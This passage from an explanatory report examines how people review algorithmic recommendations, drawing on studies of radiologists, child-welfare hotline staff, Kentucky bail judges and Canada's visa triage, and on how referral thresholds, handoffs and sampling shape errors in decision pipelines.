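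A more recent experiment found much less of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The rates of switching to wrong advice were 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. The two experiments measured different things, so the difference between their results is not evidence of progress, and neither gives a rate that could be applied to a benefits office. The 2026 experiment also did not test for errors of omission.

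Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate under either label.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An office that requires a long form for each override but only one click to agree should therefore expect fewer overrides, even if the model gets no better.

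Designers often add explanations in the hope that reviewers will notice bad advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make over-reliance worse, and reduce it only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check a link to a payslip that contradicts a claimant's stated income, but can't easily check a paragraph on why the claim resembles past fraud.

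### Radiologists who used good advice badly

Reviewers can also give a machine too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

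The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy doesn't show how well current systems perform. It still outperformed 78 per cent of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the researchers calculated that an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' judgements would score 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but did not make those answers more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. This gain was small, but it is direct evidence that independent information helps.

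Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow is nine times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of the condition at 50 per cent. If the AI warns of the condition because of the same shadow, and the radiologist counts the warning as new evidence, the estimate wrongly rises to 90 per cent.

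Lack of effort probably doesn't explain these mistakes, because a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct the mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. This is close to learning to defer, in which the system chooses who decides each case.

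### When people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that unlike tasks could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

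Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same interface:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
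| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, so the averages are mostly of historical interest, but the pattern may last longer. If it does, a better model makes it harder for a reviewer to improve the outcome, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

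Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers should build human learning into such experiments and test its effect. Reviewers in many real pipelines also have little chance to learn, because they rarely find out how a case turned out.

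AI assistance can improve human review when the task is well chosen. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking default judgments, which courts issue against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. The reviewer has to confirm several requirements, such as evidence that the person agreed to the debt, and the assistant cites the relevant documents. In a sample of 204, people with the assistant were more accurate than people without it and took 24 to 34 per cent less time, a saving that was statistically significant for all but two requirements. The problems they identified were more often real, and there was no evidence that they missed more. This fits the research on explanations, since looking up a citation is much faster than searching the whole file.

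### Hotline staff who received wrong scores

Experiments cannot fully reproduce a job in which a mistake may leave a child in danger, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study one. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. The riskiest calls also carry a "mandatory" label, and staff can decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval. For some time the tool displayed some wrong scores because it used wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history.

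In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 calls, recalculating the scores and comparing them with what staff saw and did. Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more high-risk calls and fewer of the others.

Staff also noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so staff seem to have picked out families who needed help.

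Staff were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 57 per cent of the calls that were labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all calls with that label. Some of the families in the mislabelled calls may have needed a visit anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Staff heard the call and could open the original records, which still showed the correct history. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed and had the authority to disagree with it. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered most. They also wonder whether staff who start work after a tool arrives will develop the same skill.

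How well staff catch errors also depends on the type of error. If a zero appears where the records list three earlier investigations, anyone with access to the records can see the mistake. Staff might do much worse if the data were right and the prediction was wrong, because no record they could check at the time of the call would show the error.

### Judges who chose when to disagree

Bail judges in Kentucky had to weigh this kind of prediction, a risk score that estimated whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The Minneapolis Fed explains that 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, which a defendant has to post to leave jail, if the risk was low or moderate.

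The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright (2025) could estimate the effect of the recommendation itself in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk cases, partly because some judges began using the scores only when the policy required it. After accounting for these judges, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 per cent rise in lenient decisions for cases near the line between moderate and high risk to the recommendation alone.

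Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although a low score gave judges almost no new information about them. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a release goes wrong, a judge who followed the recommendation shares responsibility with whoever designed it, while a judge who went against it is solely responsible. The results fit this explanation but don't prove what the judges were thinking. If the explanation is right, people may follow a recommendation they do not especially trust.

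However, a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that Kentucky's judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates. The incarceration finding is compatible with Albright's result, because a change in bail terms does not always change who stays in jail.

Albright found that the judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite related work showing that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, which widened the racial gap further. The judges' decisions produced these unequal results even though the same threshold applied to everyone in the state. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that differences in how staff followed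 the tool added to racial disparities.

An override is useful only if it improves on the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests this by comparing pretrial misconduct at equal release rates, because a judge could otherwise lower the rate of misconduct by jailing more people. Misconduct differed considerably between judges who released the same share of defendants, so some judges were using their discretion much better than others.

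### Volume, rare errors and what people see first

Even a competent reviewer with authority may miss more errors when the workload grows, and the office may not notice. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an organisation responds only to the errors it sees, which are the ones reviewers catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are wrong and reviewers catch 45 of them. The volume then doubles, and hurried reviewers catch 60 of the 100 wrong cases. Missed errors have risen from 5 to 40, but a monthly report of errors caught shows an increase from 45 to 60, which looks like an improvement.

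Rare errors create a different difficulty, because a reviewer who seldom finds one might become less attentive. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5 per cent of the time. At 40 cases a day, a careful reviewer would find about one error a week and confirm that the machine was right in every other case.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) studied this incentive with an AI model as the reviewer, so its results do not directly apply to people. The model checked financial drafts by looking up figures one line at a time. The researchers told it that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking everything took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of drafts contained an error. This is the referral rule with a detection rate of 100 per cent. The model checked more when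 told that errors were more common, though not exactly as the rule predicts. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups it caught 0, 32, 48 and 100 per cent of the planted errors, so a quick check was far better than none, but three lookups still missed more than half.

When a reviewer sees the machine's advice may also matter. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* finds that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The initial decision also leaves a record of what the advice changed. But forming a view first does not teach reviewers how much weight to give the machine's advice. In one version of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists assessed fifty patients without AI and then the same fifty with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnosis.

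DWP avoids the question of order by hiding the risk score altogether, so its reviewers cannot defer to it.

### What a low override rate can mean

Managers often want to know how frequently staff overrule the machine because overrides are easy to count, but the rate is much harder to interpret. In the invented offices below, reviewers all override 2 per cent of recommendations.

| Office | Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones reversed | Right ones reversed | Override rate | Decisions wrong after review |
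|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Poor model, reviewers who override at random | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11.6% |

Careful reviewers in the first office correct nearly all of a good model's few errors, while inattentive reviewers in the second office leave 8 per cent of people with a wrong decision. Random overrides are worse than no review because they reverse more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

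To tell these offices apart, a manager needs to find out which recommendations were wrong, for instance by planting errors or having a second person independently review a sample. An override rate of zero is easier to judge. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. But a reviewer could pass that test by overriding the machine once a month.

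A high override rate is not proof of good review either, because reviewers may overrule sound recommendations, or overrule more often for one group than another, as Kentucky's judges did. Setting a target for overrides could also do harm, because staff in the second office could meet a target of 5 per cent by reversing correct recommendations, without finding any more errors.

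## Where risk gathers in a pipeline and how to find it

Reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them, and only with the information and time they have. Errors can also arise before a case reaches a reviewer or after it leaves one. A stronger claim is that risk concentrates at these handoffs, because organisations test each step separately, but the outcome depends on how the steps work together, and often nobody is responsible for that.

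### Does risk concentrate at handoffs?

The automated and human steps in a pipeline are commonly tested separately. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers judge most predictive models in areas such as health care and social services by their accuracy, and that nobody has to show that the resulting decisions help people. In one pilot they describe, a tool recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, but caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good recommendations could not have made much difference.

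The 10,000-case example shows how testing the model and the reviewers separately can overstate how many harmful cases the pipeline catches. At a threshold of 0.05, the model refers 430 of the 510 harmful cases, or 84 per cent. Suppose a separate test, which gives reviewers four minutes per case, finds that they catch 90 per cent of the harmful cases they see. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the pipeline will catch 76 per cent. It catches 59 per cent, because the model refers 2,000 cases in total, which leaves reviewers only two minutes for each. Both tests were accurate, but neither measured how reviewers perform under the workload the model creates.

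Safety engineers have long known that a system can fail even when each part works as intended. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that analysing parts separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together, and if no feedback runs between them. One of their examples is a car ferry service in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, as designed, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that good results on tests of fairness or robustness are necessary, but do not establish that the whole system is safe.

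The evidence that handoffs lack an owner is weaker. Lowenstein's *Project Zero for AI Governance*, an article by a US law firm, warns that companies which treat data protection, safety and compliance as separate projects will "leave gaps no one owns". This is practitioners' opinion after a trade conference, with no figures. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete example from a Dutch city where caseworkers use Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility. Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, while incident reports go to the software company. The city does not track error rates, and its own assessment describes errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". A fault that affected many claimants could therefore look like a series of unrelated complaints.

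A poor model or the wrong goal can matter more than any handoff. Liu and colleagues cite a hospital model that missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, so doctors got no alert for those patients. Kroll and colleagues cite a US model that used patients' past health-care costs to judge who needed extra care. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Faster queues and clearer screens would not have helped, because the error came from using cost to measure need.

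Staff can also catch errors at handoffs, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did when their tool displayed wrong scores. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a later study of the same tool in which staff reduced the racial bias of its recommendations by overriding them. Saxena and Guha's own two years of fieldwork at another agency show that such corrections add to staff workloads. Caseworkers there did extra "repair work" when algorithms disrupted normal procedures, with no extra time for it.

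It is also hard to tell which errors to attribute to a handoff. At a threshold of 0.10, the example pipeline lets through 186 harmful cases, including 150 that nobody reviews and 36 that reviewers miss. One could blame either the model or the threshold for some of the 150 unreviewed cases. A better model would have given some of them a higher score, but a threshold of 0.05 would have referred 70 of them with the existing model. The claim that risk concentrates at handoffs is a reason to examine them, but it is not established, because none of these works measures what share of harm in real pipelines begins there.

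### Failures that belong to the join

Some failures, such as the loss of context, would not exist without a handoff. De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the Avola software applies the law correctly to an out-of-date record. The caseworker trusts the software because it "implements the law", does not check the facts, and refuses someone who qualifies.

When a system applies a default outcome to cases nobody has read in time, a backlog can leave some referred cases with no human review. Suppose a bank holds suspicious payments for review and releases any that nobody has read within 24 hours. The model refers 1,000 a day and staff can read 800, so the queue grows by 200 a day. After four days it holds a full day's work, and from then on about 200 payments a day reach the time limit and go out unread. The referral rate hasn't changed, so a report based on it would show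 that the bank still sends every suspicious payment to a person.

Responsibility for the overall result can be unclear even when every step has a manager. For example, a data team may set the threshold for referring cases to reviewers while an operations manager sets the reviewers' rota. The data team can meet its target for fraud referred, and the operations manager can meet a target for cases closed, even if reviews become too short to be useful and neither is accountable for the detection rate.

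The last of these failures occurs when reviewers' decisions become training data for the next model. In the example pipeline with a threshold of 0.10, reviewers who wrongly refuse 5 per cent of honest cases refuse 356 cases a day, of which 324 are harmful and 32 are honest. If the organisation records every refusal as fraud and every approval as honest, it mislabels those 32 honest cases as fraud and 186 harmful cases as honest. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the model to clear a suspicious case also trains the next model to treat similar cases as safe.

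### How missing outcomes hide errors

The records are most misleading below the threshold. They show no fraud among the 9,000 cases that scored under 0.10, although 150 of those cases are harmful. A model trained on these records would underestimate the risk of such cases and might give future ones even lower scores.

Missing outcomes also make performance look better than it is. A manager who checks the reviewed cases will find that staff caught 324 of 360 harmful ones, or 90 per cent. Staff caught 64 per cent of all 510 harmful cases, but the manager can't calculate that without knowing about the 150 that weren't reviewed.

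Refusals create a similar gap. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an immigration department never learns whether a refused visitor would have gone home on time.

### Canada's visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has addressed some of these problems in its visitor visa system. According to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), IRCC began using models for online applications from China and India in 2018, and a third model has covered all other countries since January 2022.

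*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) draws on interviews with government staff to describe how the triage system divides the work. Applicants must be eligible, which means meeting the requirements for the visa, and admissible, which depends on matters such as security and criminal records. Rules approved by experienced officers first send complex applications to an officer. A model then sorts the others into three tiers. The system approves eligibility by itself for Tier 1, the simplest applications. Officers decide eligibility in Tiers 2 and 3, check admissibility for all applicants, and make every final decision.

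The model is a decision tree, a series of questions that divides applications into groups with similar characteristics. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which summarises released government files, explains that the software looks for combinations of characteristics that consistently led to the same decision in the past. A rule's "confidence threshold" is how consistently its combination did so. The threshold therefore measures the consistency of officers' past decisions, which may have been wrong.

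The system IRCC uses to sort temporary resident visa applications can approve applicants but cannot refuse them or recommend a refusal. Eligibility checks on simple applications are 87 per cent faster, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). But the system may still disadvantage the people it does not approve, because they wait for an officer who might take the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign. IRCC says that it trains officers not to do this. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, add that officers do not see the rules or the system's analysis.

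Das and colleagues compared IRCC's official impact assessment with applicants' posts on Reddit. The assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", while applicants described delays and refusals that affected job offers and family visits, including a visit by parents hoping to be there for a birth. Reddit posters are not a representative sample, and their posts can't show how much of any delay came from the triage. Applicants can't find out either. A lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* says the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage played a role, and there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification.

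Nalbandian reports that IRCC checked its automated approvals by sending 10 per cent of Tier 1 applications each day to officers who did not know that the system had already approved them. From the launch until 19 February 2020, the officers and the model agreed on 99 per cent of these applications. The department also made a Director General the decision-maker of record for all automated eligibility approvals, so a named official has been responsible for this handoff.

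The 99 per cent figure is less informative than it seems because high agreement is expected in Tier 1, which consists of applications that officers would almost certainly approve. The figure also measures only whether the model and officers agreed, not whether either was right. One of the lawyers in New Canadian Media's report cites internal figures of under two minutes of review per application. If officers spent no longer than that on the sampled files, they and the model could easily have missed the same things. The test also leaves out Tiers 2 and 3, where someone might wait months for an approval that a better model would have given at once.

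For the other 90 per cent of Tier 1, IRCC told officers not to reopen the eligibility decision unless relevant information came up during later checks. Nalbandian worries that this encourages them to accept the model's decisions without being sure. The instruction is reasonable if the sampling is good, because repeating every check would remove the benefit of the system, but it means the sample has to find almost all the errors. IRCC also tracks how visitors behave after they arrive, which is a better test than agreement, but it can do this only for people it admitted.

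Some of the department's handoffs get no formal assessment. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a tool that assigns study permit applications to officers and says the tool needs no impact assessment because it does not make or recommend a decision about a client. But which officer reads an application, and how soon, can affect the result.

### Mapping the handoffs

An inventory of AI tools would miss most of these problems. Lowenstein's article recommends mapping where AI makes or influences decisions. In its example, a customer service department uses one tool to draft replies, another to decide which customers have priority, and a third to issue refunds. A map shows that the three tools together determine who gets money back. The article suggests starting with three to five sets of decisions that affect people in regulated or sensitive areas.

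A team can make such a map by following real cases:

1. Choose about 20 recent cases. Include some that scored just above and just below the threshold, an override, an appeal, and a case that reached a time limit.
2. Trace each case from the first input to its effect on someone, using system records and conversations with the staff who handled it.
3. Mark every point where the case, or the authority to decide it, passed between software and a person, and record the eight items below.
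4. Compare the result with the official description of the process, and ask people outside the organisation what is missing.

Tier 1 of Canada's system shows what an entry might look like.

| Item | Question | Entry for Tier 1 visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What causes the handoff? | The officers' rules find nothing complex, and the model chooses Tier 1 |
| Volume | How many cases pass? | IRCC counts the applications in each tier daily |
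| Information passed | What does the next person see? | An eligibility approval, without the rules behind it |
| Time allowed | How long does that person have? | Under two minutes, if the lawyer's figure applies to this tier |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts? | The eligibility approval stands, but no visa follows without an officer |
| Authority | What can the person change? | The officer can overturn eligibility and makes the final decision |
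| Reversibility | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Easily before the final decision, with more difficulty after the visitor arrives |
| Owner | Who answers for it? | A Director General |

Outsiders are worth asking because they notice different things. De Troya and colleagues held workshops about Avola with city staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups. City staff brought up the politicians who approve the system. Campaigners asked what the incident reports contained and what anyone did about them, and an ombudsman's employee suggested that records might be out of date. Only eight people took part, but they identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not show.

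### What hazard analysis adds

A map describes what happens at each handoff. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is used to work out what could go wrong there. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone a benefit. They then draw who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. A controller is anyone or anything that gives instructions and receives feedback. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, computer programs and AI agents as controllers, and notes that STPA also works on systems already in use.

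For the third step, analysts go through a standard list of ways in which an action can go wrong. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. Applied to the referral of a benefit claim, four of these might look like this:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | A forged claim scores 0.09 and goes straight to payment |
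| Incorrect | An honest claim goes into the queue just before the claimant's rent is due |
| Mistimed | The referral reaches the reviewer after the payment has left |
| Too long | The hold stays in place after the reviewer has approved the claim |

STPA's main benefit is that it includes people who never handle a case. The manager who sets the threshold is also a controller, and acts on beliefs about the pipeline. Suppose the manager believes reviewers have four minutes per case and lowers the threshold to catch more fraud. But half the reviewers are off sick that week, so the rest have only two minutes per case, and the change makes things worse. The model and the remaining reviewers did their jobs, and the fault is that nobody told the manager about the absences in time.

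Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose such faults. A controller may lack the feedback needed to choose a safe action, or feedback may go to someone who can't act on it, like the caseworkers who receive complaints about Avola. Speed makes this worse, because a model can refer a thousand extra cases before a manager opens the morning report. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors of timing and duration could be particularly hard to overcome when AI acts faster than the people controlling it.

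Leveson and Thomas also say that, in many comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and others, at lower cost. They helped to develop and promote the method, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. STPA also does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. De Troya and colleagues describe several ways Avola could harm claimants, but do not show that any has happened. An organisation needs measurements to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

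### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong at a referral:

- **Referral rate**, by day and by group, including the busiest days.
- **Queue age**, especially the age of the oldest cases and the number that reached a time limit unread.
- **Minutes per case**, including how many reviews were very short. An average of four minutes could come from a few long reviews and hundreds that lasted ten seconds.
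- **Outcomes on both sides of the line.** If 15 per cent of the cases scored just under 0.10 prove harmful, the model understates the risk there and the threshold is letting through more than its owner intended.
- **Cases per small step in the threshold**, which shows how much a change would do before anyone makes it.

The last of these is easy to calculate and can be surprising. In the 10,000-case example, 1,000 cases score between 0.05 and 0.10, and 600 score between 0.10 and 0.30. If cases are spread evenly within each band, each step of 0.01 contains 200 cases just below the 0.10 threshold and 30 just above it. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 therefore refers 200 more cases, while raising it to 0.11 refers 30 fewer.

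The smaller threshold gives reviewers 200 more cases, an increase of 20 per cent, and cuts their time per case from 4 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds. About 14 of the extra cases are harmful. Reviewers now detect 90 per cent of the harmful cases they see, and they would have to detect about 87 per cent in the shorter time to catch as many as before. Raising the threshold to 0.11, which looks like an equal change on a settings page, would release about six harmful cases and free only 3 per cent of reviewers' time.

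Real scores are rarely so evenly spread. A decision tree like Canada's gives the same score to every case in a group, so a small change in the threshold may affect no cases or an entire group. If 800 of the 1,000 cases between 0.05 and 0.10 had a score of exactly 0.095, lowering the threshold to 0.09 would nearly double the number of referrals. A chart of the number of cases at each score would show these clusters before the threshold is changed.

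### Sampling below the threshold

Outcomes below the line are the hardest of the five measures to obtain, because somebody has to review cases that the pipeline would normally let through. To measure them, an organization chooses some of these cases at random, mixes them with ordinary referrals so that reviewers can't tell them apart, and records what the reviewers find. If staff picked the cases themselves, they would tend to pick odd-looking ones, and the results would not apply to the rest. Banks, including U.S. Bank, have used below-threshold tests on their alerts for suspicious transactions.

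In the example, 150 of the 9,000 cases below 0.10 are harmful, or 1.7 per cent. A random sample of 300 would contain about five. If reviewers found five, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.9 per cent, so anywhere from 50 to 350 harmful cases might be getting through each day. A range that wide is a poor guide to whether the threshold is right. At four minutes each, the 300 reviews would also take up 30 per cent of the day's review time.

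Spreading the work over time is better. Reviewing 60 cases a day for 50 days takes 6 per cent of review time and produces a sample of 3,000. That sample would contain about 50 harmful cases and narrow the estimate to between 110 and 200 harmful cases a day. Halving the sampling error generally takes four times as many cases. This method assumes that the pattern of fraud stays much the same for 50 days, and a new kind of fraud could do a lot of damage before it appeared in the sample.

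Even if a sample of 300 contains no harmful cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 90 cases a day. Random variation can also cause false alarms. If officers check 100 Canadian applications a day and would disagree with the model on 1 per cent of all Tier 1 cases, agreement in the daily sample would fall below 99 per cent on about one day in four.

A team that wants to know whether to move the threshold should take more of its sample from just below it. If it took 150 cases from the band between 0.05 and 0.10 and 150 from those under 0.05, it would expect to find about 12 harmful cases, or 4 per cent of the sample. That overstates the rate for all cases below the threshold, because the riskier band supplied half the sample but has only a ninth of the cases. The team has to calculate a rate for each band and weight it by the band's size, which brings the estimate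 back to 1.7 per cent. This design gives a much better estimate of the rate near the threshold, but not of the total.

Reviewers' own mistakes can do more damage than sampling error. If they catch 90 per cent of harmful cases and wrongly mark 5 per cent of harmless ones as harmful, they will report harm in about 6.4 per cent of the cases below the line, almost four times the true rate. More than three-quarters of these reports will be wrong, because nearly all the cases below the line are harmless and even a small error rate produces many false reports. A larger sample would not correct this, so a second person should check every case reported as harmful.

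### Ranking three handoffs

An organisation that has mapped and measured its handoffs still has to decide which to deal with first. The table applies the 10,000-case example to benefit claims, with a threshold of 0.10. It assumes that a quarter of the 32 honest people refused each day ask the department to reconsider, and that all of those requests succeed.

| Handoff | Claims a day | Uncorrected errors a day | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who would notice? |
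|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring claim goes to payment without review | 9,000 | 150 harmful claims paid | Partly, by recovering the money | Nobody, without sampling |
| High-scoring claim goes to a reviewer | 1,000 | 36 harmful claims approved | Partly, by recovering the money | A second reviewer who checked the file |
| Refused claimant has to ask for reconsideration | 356 | 24 honest people left without money | Back payment would not restore a lost home | The claimant, who may not know how to object |

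Ranking by volume puts the low-scoring claims first and reconsideration last, but ranking by cost can put reconsideration first. If each harmful claim costs £200, the low-scoring claims cost £30,000 a day and the reviewers' misses cost £7,200. If a wrongful refusal also costs £200, reconsideration comes last at £4,800 a day. If a wrongful refusal instead costs £2,000, because the claimant can't pay the rent, reconsideration comes first at £48,000. Reconsideration ranks first whenever a wrongful refusal costs more than £1,250.

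The higher figure seems more realistic for a benefit that people rely on for food and rent, and the harm is also the hardest to undo. Reconsideration should therefore come first. The low-scoring claims should come second, because without sampling nobody would know about those errors. Review comes third, although the wrongful refusals begin there and fewer mistakes by reviewers would mean fewer people needed reconsideration. The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of wrongly refused claimants ask for reconsideration. If three-quarters did, only eight people a day would be left without money, at a cost of £16,000, and the low-scoring claims would move to the top. A department could estimate the real proportion by having someone independently review a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

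## When changing a threshold is a governance event

A department that has ranked its handoffs will want to change some of them, and a threshold is usually the easiest thing to change. An engineer can do it in a minute, without new software or extra staff. Whether the engineer should need permission first depends on what the change does.

A governance event is a change that materially alters who decides or which errors an organisation accepts, and so needs an accountable person's approval and a record. It overlaps with some more familiar categories:

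- A routine setting change alters a value but has little effect on who decides or which errors occur. Moving a threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 is routine if almost no cases score between the two.
- A model update replaces or retrains the model that produces the scores. It is a governance event only if it changes the resulting decisions enough.
- An incident is a harm or a near miss, such as a week of wrongly stopped payments. An incident may expose a governance event that nobody approved, but many governance events are well planned and harm no one.

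"Governance event" has no standard definition, and organisations disagree about which changes matter. According to NHIMG, which publishes security guidance, some vendors and internal policies count only changes to a model's weights as significant, while others include prompts, data sources, tools and policy settings. Kovrr's *Change control for AI records that survive an audit*, a software vendor's guide, describes adjusting a threshold within a range agreed in advance as "a logged event rather than a governance exercise". *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposed control system for AI that coordinates hospital care, would require a safety and operations board to approve the same kind of adjustment.

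The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. MathWorks, a software company, points out that US banks must now decide for themselves whether to keep practices from the older text, such as change control and monitoring overrides.

### The argument for approval

The case for treating some threshold changes as governance events has three premises:

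1. A threshold determines who gets human attention and which errors an organisation accepts.
2. Those are policy choices, and someone should answer for them.
3. A material change to the threshold changes both.

If all three are true, a material change needs approval from someone who will answer for it.

In the simplest case, a threshold depends only on how bad each type of error is relative to the other. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) considers whether to offer a dead donor's kidney to patients in the usual order or outside it. Let p be the probability that the kidney belongs in the usual order. Wrongly keeping it there has a loss of 1, and wrongly taking it out has a loss of β. The expected loss is 1 − p for keeping it and βp for taking it out, so the kidney should stay in the usual order when p is at least 1/(1 + β).

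If β is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. Lowering the threshold to one-half has the same effect as raising β to 1, which doubles the weight on wrongly taking a kidney out of order. The paper tests values of β from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from about 0.91 down to 0.10.

Many people who set thresholds never make this calculation. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reviews research on medical decisions and finds that thresholds in practice have generally not been based on the best threshold, even though it has been known since 1975 for cases where the probabilities and the patient's preferences are clear. A common recommendation is to act when the probability exceeds one-half, which makes sense if both kinds of error are equally bad and the model is correct. A hospital that uses one-half out of habit has accepted a particular balance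 of errors without choosing it. It is therefore hard to argue that existing thresholds reflect a considered policy, which is a good reason to ask someone to decide what the policy should be.

Some people who design such controls also see these as policy choices. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), on limiting what AI agents can do inside a company, leaves its threshold for the owner of the security policy to set. Data on the company's systems inform that choice but do not determine it. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) describe the weights in their scoring system as a governance choice that will vary with an organisation's appetite for risk.

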